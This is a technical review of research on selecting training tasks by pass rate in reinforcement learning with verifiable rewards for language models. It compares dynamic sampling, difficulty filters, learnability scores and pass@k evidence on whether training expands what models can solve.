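DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so that each batch contains only mixed groups. If a share q of the generated groups are mixed, the program must generate about 1/q groups for every one it keeps.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether this is worthwhile. They gave each method the same budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded rollouts. They carried out 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters and chose the main comparisons in advance. They repeated each comparison with different random seeds, the starting values that determine which tasks and answers a run draws.

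In ordinary GRPO runs on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, half the groups contained both successes and failures, 36% were all failures and 14% were all successes, so dynamic sampling would have to generate roughly twice as many rollouts for each update. On this model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one, dynamic sampling finished 1.8 percentage points below ordinary GRPO at equal tokens (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.7 points), because its better updates did not make up for there being fewer of them.

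Dynamic sampling might do better if the methods were compared at equal training time. A discarded group needs no weight update, and updates took 61% of the training time when Singh and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on another of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their batches were also much smaller than DAPO's, with 8 tasks and 8 rollouts per task, compared with 512 tasks and 16 rollouts per task.

To save the computation spent on generating answers, a developer has to know a task's difficulty before the model attempts it. Singh and colleagues tried to predict this difficulty. For each update, they had the language model read 24 candidate tasks, then applied a simple linear model to its internal state to predict its chance of solving each one. They trained on the six tasks with predictions nearest to one half, plus two chosen at random from the others.

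Using the predictor to choose eight of 24 candidate tasks raised accuracy on unseen problems by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B at equal tokens, averaged over more than 50 seeds each. At equal training time, including the time spent making predictions, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing eight at random gave no clear gain, so the improvement came from the predictor's selection. The other four models did not gain significantly from the same pool of problems.

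### Whether tasks near one half teach the most

The prediction experiments can also test the variance argument directly, because researchers can move the target away from one half. Singh and colleagues moved it for Qwen3-0.6B and got the following results at equal tokens. The row for a target of 0.7 averages six seeds, and the other rows average 18.

| Tasks selected | All rollouts failed (%) | All rollouts succeeded (%) | Mixed groups (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
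|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no selection | 35.9 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| Random choice among candidates | 35.3 | 14.4 | 50.3 | 44.7 |
| Predicted success nearest 0.5 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Predicted success nearest 0.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| Predicted success nearest 0.85 | 15.1 | 34.4 | 50.5 | 46.4 |

Aiming for a pass rate of 0.85 helped as much as aiming for 0.5, even though it produced no more mixed groups than random choice. If the number of mixed groups determined how much the model learned, aiming for 0.85 should have given no gain over random choice. However, many of the tasks had pass rates well away from the 0.85 target, because the program chose from 24 candidates and added two at random.

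Aiming at harder tasks gave worse results. With a target of 0.25, Qwen3-0.6B finished 2.8 points lower than with a target of 0.5, and Qwen2.5-1.5B finished 1.0 point lower. In both cases the gain over ordinary GRPO disappeared. Under the variance argument, targets of 0.25 and 0.75 should be equally good, so it does not predict this difference between harder and easier tasks.

Singh and colleagues propose that selecting tasks with a success rate near one half helps when the candidates are hard on average, because it then moves training towards easier tasks. They formed this explanation after seeing the results of five experiments, then tested it with six new predictions, five of which held. Four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common result anyway. Having fewer failed groups cannot be the whole explanation, because aiming for a success rate of 0.85 cut the share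 of failed groups from 25% to 10% on Qwen3-1.7B without improving accuracy.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They asked which tenth of a task collection is best to train on if a developer can use only one tenth. Their main collection was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. They ran each model five times on every problem, then compared training on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median and a random tenth. The number of rollouts per problem and the number of updates were the same for all four.

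| Training problems from GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, gain in points | Qwen3-14B, gain in points | Phi-4, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the largest gain for all three models. The largest gain in the main results is 40.3 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B, although the abstract reports gains of up to 47%. The hardest problems had a larger advantage over the easiest problems than over a random selection, which they beat by 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 points. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, the advantage over random selection was 4 to 15 points, but the training set had only about a dozen problems.

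Whether these results count against feasibility filters depends on whether the hardest problems had low pass rates or pass rates of zero. Pikus and colleagues do not give the distribution, but in another of their experiments, between 343 and 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, depending on the model, had a measured pass rate below 25%, meaning at most one success in five attempts. The hardest tenth therefore probably consisted mostly of problems with no successes in five attempts. The filter that Motif Technologies used with its starting model would have removed these problems, because it requires at least one success in five.

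Many of these problems cannot have kept a true pass rate of zero, because 30–40% of the groups generated during training on the hardest tenth contained both successes and failures. Runs lasted 1,000 updates with one problem each, so the model trained on most of the 747 problems only once or twice. The starting model could probably solve some of them occasionally, since a model with a 0.2 chance of solving a problem fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Others may have become solvable as the model learned from the rest. The figures do not distinguish between these possibilities or show how many of the remaining groups were all failures.

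It is also unclear what made the problems hard. The models gained more than 30 points on grade-school mathematics, which suggests they may have been learning the answer format the verifier expects as well as learning to reason better. A model can learn a missing format quickly, and it would learn it best from problems where it had been getting the format wrong. Pikus and colleagues tested one model on harder material, 15 problems from the 2025 AIME. Its pass@8 rose from 33.3% to 40.0% after training on the hardest GSM8K problems, a difference of one problem.

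Much of the disagreement between Pikus and colleagues and Singh and colleagues comes from what each means by "hard". Pikus and colleagues ranked problems within a collection that their models found fairly easy. Only 19–25% of groups from the middle tenth were mixed, so those problems were not near a pass rate of one half, and the hardest tenth produced the most mixed groups. Singh and colleagues used competition problems, on which the small models that benefited from selection already had many failed groups, and harder tasks produced more. A developer who knows only that a problem is in the hardest tenth of its collection therefore cannot tell whether choosing it will produce more mixed groups or more failed ones.

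Evidence from outside mathematics is weaker. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, for which a second language model checked the response against a list of criteria. They compared three difficulty bands based on how often the starting model met the criteria:

| Pass-rate band | Training examples | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Legal reasoning |
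|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The band centred on one half did best on legal reasoning, while a somewhat harder band did best on both parts of Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult requests. The hardest band had less than half as many examples as the others, so its lower Arena-Hard scores may be due to a shortage of data. The rewards were also weighted scores over many criteria, so the formula p(1 − p) does not apply to them directly.

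Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a filter matters more than where its limits are set. In a separate experiment, removing the filter lowered the score on difficult prompts by 6.8 points. That experiment used a different model to grade the final responses, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table.

### Faster learning or a better final model

A filter can help a model learn faster without improving its final performance. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, most of the benefit came early. Selecting tasks that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about half the time put it 2.6 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after three sixteenths of the token budget, but only 0.8 points ahead by the end. Selection reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with about 78% of the tokens.

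When Qwen3-0.6B was trained with twice the budget, the lead from selecting tasks shrank from 1.9 points at the original stopping point to 0.5, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, improved this model as much as selecting tasks did. Part of a filter's apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing it with a baseline that learns too slowly.

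Bae and colleagues found a more lasting effect. Their runs had mostly stopped improving after 128 of the 256 updates, and the filtered ones levelled off at a higher score than ordinary GRPO. But they did not adjust the learning rate of the unfiltered run to see whether it could catch up, and each of its batches held only 16 problems, some of which contributed little or nothing. Larger unfiltered batches might have given the same benefit.

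## Whether a task's pass rate before training predicts what training will improve

Developers who select tasks by pass rate use current performance to predict future improvement. A task's learnability is how much training on it would improve the model, on that task or on others.

The word "learnability" has other uses. Pikus and colleagues call a group of rollouts learnable if it includes both successes and failures, and *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses "learnability" for the variance of a task's success. Two tasks with the same pass rate are equally learnable in those senses, but training may improve performance on one more than on the other.

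### Pruning data that comes with answers

Researchers had already studied which examples to keep in supervised training, where each example comes with its correct answer. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simple classifier that learns to sort points into two classes. Points are harder to classify the closer they lie to the boundary between the classes. When data was plentiful, keeping only the hardest points worked much better than keeping a random selection, because the classifier could learn roughly where the boundary was from either set and needed the hard points to refine it. When data was scarce, it was better to keep the easiest points. An image-recognition network showed the same switch.

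An example can also be hard to predict because its label is wrong. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) found that most of the examples a model predicted worst had wrong labels. To find examples that were learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt, they trained a small second model on separate data and subtracted its error on each example from the main model's error. The difference is small if both models do badly, which probably means the label is wrong or the example is unusual, or if both do well, which means the main model has little left to learn from the example. A large difference means the main model has yet to learn something that can be learnt from other data. On a million clothing photographs labelled from the web, this method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection.

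Several assumptions behind these results fail when a model learns from its own rollouts:

- In supervised training, even the hardest example shows the model the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a task that the model always fails gives it no correct attempt to imitate, so keeping the very hardest tasks can leave it with nothing to learn from.
- Sorscher and colleagues scored each example once, before the main training. A reinforcement learning task produces different rollouts as the model changes, so its value changes too.
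- Mindermann and colleagues assumed that data was so abundant that skipping a useful example cost little. Carefully built software tasks are too expensive to skip so freely.

### Tasks with the same pass rate that improve differently

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that problems with equal pass rates before training diverged after it in every pair of models tested. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the resulting model, ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling error can't explain this, because the successes on the first problem were split almost evenly between two independent sets of 64 attempts (53 and 52).

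Models improve little on some tasks even when they find correct answers to them during training. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time, excluding those on which the model never earned a reward. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems still had pass rates below 10% at the end of each of three training runs, while 26% had improved in all three. They called the first group unlearnable.

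The gap remained when Chen, He and Zhao gave every problem exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing earlier correct rollouts where necessary. A shortage of correct rollouts on the unlearnable problems therefore does not fully explain it. They also found that the weight changes computed from correct rollouts on these problems had little in common with those computed from other problems. Training on the other problems would then do little to help with the unlearnable ones.

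Chakma and colleagues took the published lists of problems and trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model again. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, with pass rates rising by 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 updates. Its average reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 updates, compared with 0.112 for the other hard problems and 0.380 for the easy ones. Because the lists came from earlier runs, the slower learning was not just a result of sorting problems by their outcomes in the same run. But the evidence for the explanation based on weight changes became weaker. Easy problems had scored 2.3 times as high as the unlearnable ones on the similarity measure, and the ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used the same number of correct rollouts for each problem.

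### How much of the gain a pass rate predicts

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured how well pass rates predict improvement across 18 training runs. Eight began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a larger model's reasoning, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Most of the trained models were released by different research groups, which used different data and algorithms. Duan tested the starting and trained models on competition problems, after removing any that matched problems in several public training sets. For most problems, each starting model made 256 attempts and each trained model made 64.

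The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts (156 problems for the first model and 249 for the second). For each problem, Duan subtracted the pass rate before training from the pass rate after it, and averaged this gain over the runs.

A weak correlation between pass rate and gain could mean that pass rate is a poor predictor, or that gains are mostly luck and nothing could predict them. To tell these apart, Duan estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that any predictor could be expected to reach. The method is to divide the runs into two halves, average each problem's gain within each half, and calculate the correlation r between the halves. Repeating this for every possible division gives an average r. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then

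R = 2r / (1 + r),

and the noise ceiling is √R. If the halves had a correlation of 0.68, for example, R would be 0.81 and the ceiling 0.9. Even a perfect predictor of the gain that the runs share would reach only 0.9, because the measured average would still include some variation peculiar to those runs.

The ceiling, calculated only from runs with separate origins, was 0.89 for one starting model and 0.90 for the other. On average, then, largely the same problems improved in independent runs. The table compares several predictors with the ceiling using rank correlations, where 1 means two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It covers the 127 and 191 problems for which a larger model had found a correct solution.

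| Measured before training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability the starting model gives to a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pass rate of a larger model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Best combination of all signals | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling, all runs | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Dividing a signal's squared correlation by R gives the share of the predictable variation it explains. By this measure, the starting model's pass rate explains about 4% for one model and 10% for the other. The larger model's pass rate explains 30% and 24%, and combining it with the other signals adds nothing.

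Whether training improves the pass rate on a rarely solved problem seems to depend as much on the model as on the problem. On 152 problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, the two models' average gains correlated at only 0.25. Duan also had a language model label each problem by topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and other features. Together, the labels explained 2% of the predictable variation in gains.

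The gains of a model already trained from the same starting model predicted a new run's gains better than the best signal from the starting model did. The correlations were 0.52 for the first starting model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for that signal. Some of this agreement is artificial, because Duan calculated every gain by subtracting the same estimate of the initial pass rate, so an error in that estimate shifts all the gains together. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the starting model's signals. Error in the estimated initial pass rate also slightly lowers the correlation between pass rate and gain, so 0.19 and 0.29 may be a little too low.

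These correlations come from the main sample, where pass rates are between 0 and 10%, and a predictor usually looks weaker over a narrow range than over a wide one. Duan also excluded problems with no successes in 256 attempts, so the study does not test whether training can improve performance on problems that seem impossible for the starting model, or whether anything predicts which of them will improve. The results are still relevant to feasibility filters, because many filters use far fewer attempts and so discard many problems like those in the sample.

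Duan measured improvement on test problems, most of which the models had not trained on. If a model improves on a problem after training on others, that problem is not necessarily a good one to train on.

### Measuring learnability with a short trial run

Researchers have to train on tasks to find out which ones are useful for training. *Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) defines learnability as the improvement to expect from continued training under fixed conditions, including the model, algorithm, reward, data and training budget. A task's learnability may change if any of these do.

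One study trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes through the set and sorted the problems by how their reward changed. There were six patterns: a steady rise, a gradual rise, little change, near-perfect from the start, near zero at the end, and a decline. The training was then repeated on two smaller sets that shared 256 problems. The patterns assigned to the shared problems in the two runs agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a problem that the model almost always solves at the start will show much the same pattern in any run.

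Labelling every problem this way takes a full training run, so Zhou and colleagues developed a cheaper method called TrajVal. It trains the model briefly on 512 tasks and measures its pass rate on every task in the pool before and after. A task's score is

(1 − pass rate before) × gain in pass rate,

or zero if the pass rate did not rise. Tasks with higher scores then come up more often in the main run, but none is excluded.

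Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a task's gain in the trial run provides information that its initial pass rate does not. They divided the tasks into thirds by initial pass rate, then split each third into the half that gained more and the half that gained less, keeping the two halves' average initial pass rates equal. They trained a separate model on each half and recorded its best average accuracy on tests in the same subject.

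| Training tasks | Average initial pass rate (%) | Accuracy after training on the half that gained less (%) | Accuracy after training on the half that gained more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, lowest third | 0.2 | 33.8 | 43.4 |
| Mathematics, middle third | 16.6 | 36.1 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics, highest third | 68 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Logic, lowest third | 0.0 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| Logic, middle third | 0.7 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
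| Logic, highest third | 47 | 19.4 | 19.8 |

In all six cases, the half that gained more was the better training set. In mathematics, the difference was largest among the tasks with the lowest pass rates, which are the ones feasibility filters mainly remove. Training on the better half of the lowest third, about a sixth of the pool, led to a higher peak than training on the whole pool, which peaked at 39.7%. It took longer to get there, since its average accuracy over the run was slightly lower. In logic, the lowest third's average pass rate rounded to zero, so a filter based on the starting model would have removed nearly all of those tasks. Yet the better half of them gained eight percentage points in the trial run, and training on that half gave higher accuracy than training on the other.

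Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, ran a similar experiment with a different score. They argue that a task is most useful if its groups of rollouts will be mixed later in training, so a large gain can be a bad sign. Suppose one task's pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the trial run and another's rises from 0.55 to 0.92. TrajVal's formula gives them 0.14 and 0.17, slightly favouring the second. But with eight rollouts per group, the first task has moved from mostly failed groups to mostly mixed ones, while about half of the second task's groups are now all successes. Ellison and colleagues multiply the chance of a mixed group after the trial run by the fall in the chance of a group that fails completely, which gives 0.41 for the first task and 0.001 for the second.

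They also split each third of the tasks by this score, keeping the average initial pass rate the same in both halves. In the lowest third of the mathematics tasks, training on the low-scoring half gave 32.8% accuracy, and 28.6% of groups were mixed during training. Training on the high-scoring half gave 40.1% accuracy, and 47.1% of groups were mixed.

Neither experiment matched the tasks' true pass rates exactly. Ellison and colleagues used only four rollouts per task for each measurement, so a task the model solves one time in five can look identical to one it cannot solve at all. Even if the trial run taught the model nothing, the solvable task will tend to do better in the second measurement and land in the high-scoring half. Some of the difference between the halves may therefore come from initial differences in pass rate that four rollouts were too few to detect. Yang's paired problems,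 with 128 attempts each, are better evidence that equal pass rates can lead to different outcomes.

The practical benefit was smaller than the differences between the halves. When Ellison and colleagues used their score to choose tasks from the whole pool, accuracy on mathematics rose from 37.7% to 39.5%, while TrajVal's formula gave 38.8% in the same setup. Ellison and colleagues' run matched the best result of uniform sampling after 68.5% of the training, but the trial run and two rounds of measurement had used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, TrajVal raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.1%. A version that used only the initial pass rate reached 40.8%, so also using the gain added only 0.3 percentage points to the peak, although it helped the model match uniform sampling sooner.

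Scores measured on one model were also somewhat less useful for training another. Ellison and colleagues used scores from their 1.7-billion-parameter model to train one with 4 billion parameters, which reached 49.0% accuracy. The larger model reached 48.1% with uniform sampling and 49.7% with scores measured on itself.

### Whether selection beats random sampling

Gains of one or two points are hard to establish with few training runs. Zhou and colleagues averaged two runs per method, and Ellison and colleagues averaged three. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 runs for each of 13 methods in its main experiment, and the methods' apparent advantages mostly disappeared.

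The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics, logic and science tasks, with five rollouts per task, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised the average score from 42.0% to 49.8%. Four other methods selected which rollouts to learn from, and four gave some rollouts or words more weight. None of these eight differed clearly from uniform sampling, and their average scores ranged from 0.9 points below it to 0.1 above. Three further methods changed the mixture of subjects during training, and none clearly beat a fixed, equal mixture.

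One selection method, a difficulty band, kept a group only if its measured pass rate was above 0.2 and below 0.8, which with five rollouts means two or three successes. It scored 0.08 points higher than uniform sampling (95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.82). Even a task with a pass rate of 0.5 produces such a group only 62.5% of the time, so the filter must have discarded well over a third of the groups on average. The model learned as much without them, but the filter saved no rollouts because the program had already generated them.

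This result seems to conflict with that of Bae and colleagues, whose difficulty bands raised scores by several points. One difference is that Bae and colleagues replaced rejected tasks until the batch was full, while Liang and colleagues trained on whatever remained. The number of runs may also matter. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, keeping the rollouts with the largest advantages was the best selection method after three runs, but it was worse than uniform sampling after 12.

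The choice of tests can also change which method ranks first. In experiments with another version of the model, Liang and colleagues ranked nine methods by their average on all 12 benchmarks, then by five mathematics tests and one science test. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. A filter that scores best on mathematics may therefore not be the best for training a model on several subjects.

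Liang and colleagues do not rule out a benefit from selection. Their main interval for the difficulty band includes gains of up to 0.8 points, and longer training or other settings might produce more. Their result also does not contradict the differences of seven to ten points between halves with the same initial pass rate, because they tested rules that use current rollouts rather than scores from a trial run.

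### What a pass-rate rule can sort

Pass rate is much better at predicting how well a model will do on a task than how much it will improve. Duan shows this for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B across the whole range of problems it could sometimes solve:

| Pass rate before training | Problems | Correlation with gain | Correlation with pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 10% | 156 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
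| 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 50% to just below 100% | 543 | −0.79 | 0.90 |

Above 50%, pass rate predicts gain well because it has limited room to rise. A problem at 95% can gain at most five points, so there is good reason to remove tasks the model nearly always solves. Below 50%, pass rate barely predicts which problems will improve, so a developer has little reason to expect more improvement on a task at 8% than on one at 2%.

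Tasks a model never solves before training can be poor training data as a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training three models on only the unsolved problems in a mathematics collection lowered their average scores by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points relative to training on the full collection. Training on only the medium-difficulty problems raised the scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

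But when tasks all have a measured pass rate of zero, that rate cannot show which ones are useful. Some, like many of Zhou and colleagues' logic puzzles, become solvable after a little training on other tasks. A larger model's pass rate can help identify the useful tasks, as it was the best single predictor for both of Duan's starting models. Retesting the tasks after a short trial run gives more direct evidence, although a task still at zero may only need a longer run.

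## Whether training only on solvable tasks limits what a model can learn to solve

If a developer removes every task the starting model fails, training may make the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve without enabling it to solve new ones. Accuracy on a single attempt rises whether or not the model learns to solve new tasks, so researchers also measure its reach, the set of tasks it solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts. They usually report the size of this set as the average pass@k on a test, where k is the number of attempts, often 128 or 256.

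### What pass@k shows about reach

Whether a question is within a model's reach depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write the right answer to any question. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, count a question as out of reach if the model fails it 256 times in a row. At 95% confidence, that many failures show only that the model's pass rate on the question is below about 1.2%.

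A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem can also find the answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The more different answers a model gives, the more likely it is to hit the right one by chance. When Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the average number of different answers it gave to a problem fell from 18.2 to about 4. Some of the problems that models seem to lose the ability to solve during training may therefore be ones they had solved only by lucky guesses.

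Token limits can change which model appears able to solve more problems. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, with its starting model on 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 64. With 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR at k = 15, so the shorter limit had understated what the starting model could do.

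Chance also affects whether an individual task counts as solved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, work out how often an unchanged model would appear to gain a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem c times in total over two sets of 256 attempts. If its pass rate is the same in both sets, the chance that all c successes fall in the second set is

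C(256, c) / C(512, c).

This is 0.5 for one success, 0.03 for five and below 0.01 for seven. Going from no successes to one on a problem is therefore very weak evidence of a new ability.

### The case that training mostly sharpens existing abilities

In 2025 Yue and colleagues started much of the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared models before and after RLVR. According to Yang's description of the results, the trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the starting model caught up as k grew and was ahead by k = 256. Yue and colleagues saw this crossover with six training algorithms and concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones.

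Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH collection. To see which questions the model got better at, they had the original and trained versions answer each of 500 test questions 256 times. Of the 78 questions the original solved 65 to 128 times, 83% rose to 129 or more after training, and only one fell below 65. Of those it solved one to four times, 61% stayed in that range, 22% rose above it and 17% dropped to zero.

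The last figure is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because some questions would drop to zero successes by chance. An unchanged model that solved a question once in 256 attempts would have about a 37% chance of failing every time in another 256. If the questions were spread evenly over one to four successes, about 14% would drop to zero. Training greatly improved performance on questions of moderate difficulty but did little for the hardest ones, and this contrast is much more informative.

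According to Kim and colleagues, the contrast arises because groups with only wrong answers don't affect GRPO's updates, so the easier questions in a batch determine how the model changes. Those changes can make a correct answer to a hard question even less likely, which leaves fewer successes to reverse the decline.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured this interference. To first order, an update on one solution changes the log-probability of another by

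learning rate × advantage × overlap,

where the overlap is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients, a measure of how far they depend on the same weights. During training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written fell steadily. Average accuracy on four tests rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 updates.

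Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Suppose one strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, another solves the remaining 30, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass rate is 0.5 on every problem. If training raises the use of the first strategy to 90%, the average pass rate rises to 0.66, but the pass rate on the 30 problems falls to 0.1. Whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any change to the mixture that raises the average must lower the pass rate on at least one problem.

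The proof assumes that the model uses the same mixture on every problem and that the strategies never improve. A model that learns which strategy suits which problem could improve on all 100. Liu also shows that the loss need not occur if another strategy works nearly as well on every problem, since the model can shift towards that one.

### The case that reach can grow

Those who think training can add abilities often cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. As Yao, Yu and colleagues summarise the argument in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), earlier studies stopped too soon, and a long enough run begins to find solutions the starting model did not produce.

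Yao and colleagues offer a theory in which both sides are right about different stages of training. They consider a single choice between possible next words. GRPO changes a word's score in proportion to the word's current probability, so a good but rare word gains little at first. Training raises the probability of good words that the model already uses often, which narrows the range of words it produces. Once those words are nearly certain, they are no longer better than average, and training starts to raise the rare word's probability whenever the model samples it.

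The second stage is demanding. Suppose a common word leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, a rare word always does, and the remaining words never do. The common word has a positive advantage until the model's average reward exceeds 0.8, which happens only when the rare word is more than four times as likely as all the remaining words combined. If the rare word has a probability of one in a thousand, the combined probability of the remaining words must fall below one in four thousand. The second stage also cannot begin on a task where the model never samples the rare word, however long it trains.

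Kim and colleagues also found some evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more likely. They collected up to eight correct answers per training question from the starting model and trained that same model to imitate them. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When it instead imitated correct answers written by the model after reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% scored by the reinforcement-learning model itself. They conclude that reinforcement learning had produced better responses than the starting model could give. The experiment shows that the new answers were better training data, but the starting model might still have been able to write them, since eight answers per question are a small sample of what it can produce.

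### Whether the pass@k curves really cross

Both sides of the dispute have relied on graphs in which two pass@k curves cross. Yang points out that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. The values at neighbouring k come from the same rollouts, so they rise and fall together, and a crossing requires evidence that one curve is above the other at one k and below it at another.

Yang's test uses the difference between the two models' pass@k on each problem. It repeatedly reweights the problems at random, keeping each problem's weight the same at every k, to estimate how far the whole difference curve could move by chance. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Under the test, a crossover is supported only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

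Nine publicly released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, were tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after correction for multiple tests. However, many of these comparisons had little chance of detecting a small loss. For the ProRL model at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimates that a test for any loss would detect one only 21% of the time, even with 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems.

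Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Crossover supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
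| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The ProRL model lost some reach on these problems despite its long training, although this does not contradict gains on the less familiar kinds of task it was trained on. The evidence did not establish a loss for the two larger models. Whether a crossover occurs therefore depends on the model and the conditions, and the losses here were small compared with the gains at k = 1.

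DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and each gained about a dozen. Yang shows that the crossover disappears without the 33 lost problems. This is partly arithmetic, because excluding every loss and keeping every gain rules out a deficit at k = 128. Some of the losses are also due to chance, since an unchanged model that solved a problem once in 128 attempts would fail all of another 128 about 37% of the time.

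The trained models' answers to the lost problems are better evidence that something had gone wrong. Almost all the attempts ended normally with a final answer, and 51–58% of them gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems the models could still solve. Yang also gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine problems it had lost in an earlier test. It solved none of them in 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and succeeded in 17% of attempts when given 4,096. Training had apparently made the model favor a particular mistake so strongly that it usually failed even when given most of a correct solution.

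### Training on groups with a chosen number of successes

Chen and colleagues argue that models come to solve a narrower range of problems because most training goes to problems they can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72%. On two harder tests, the average share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

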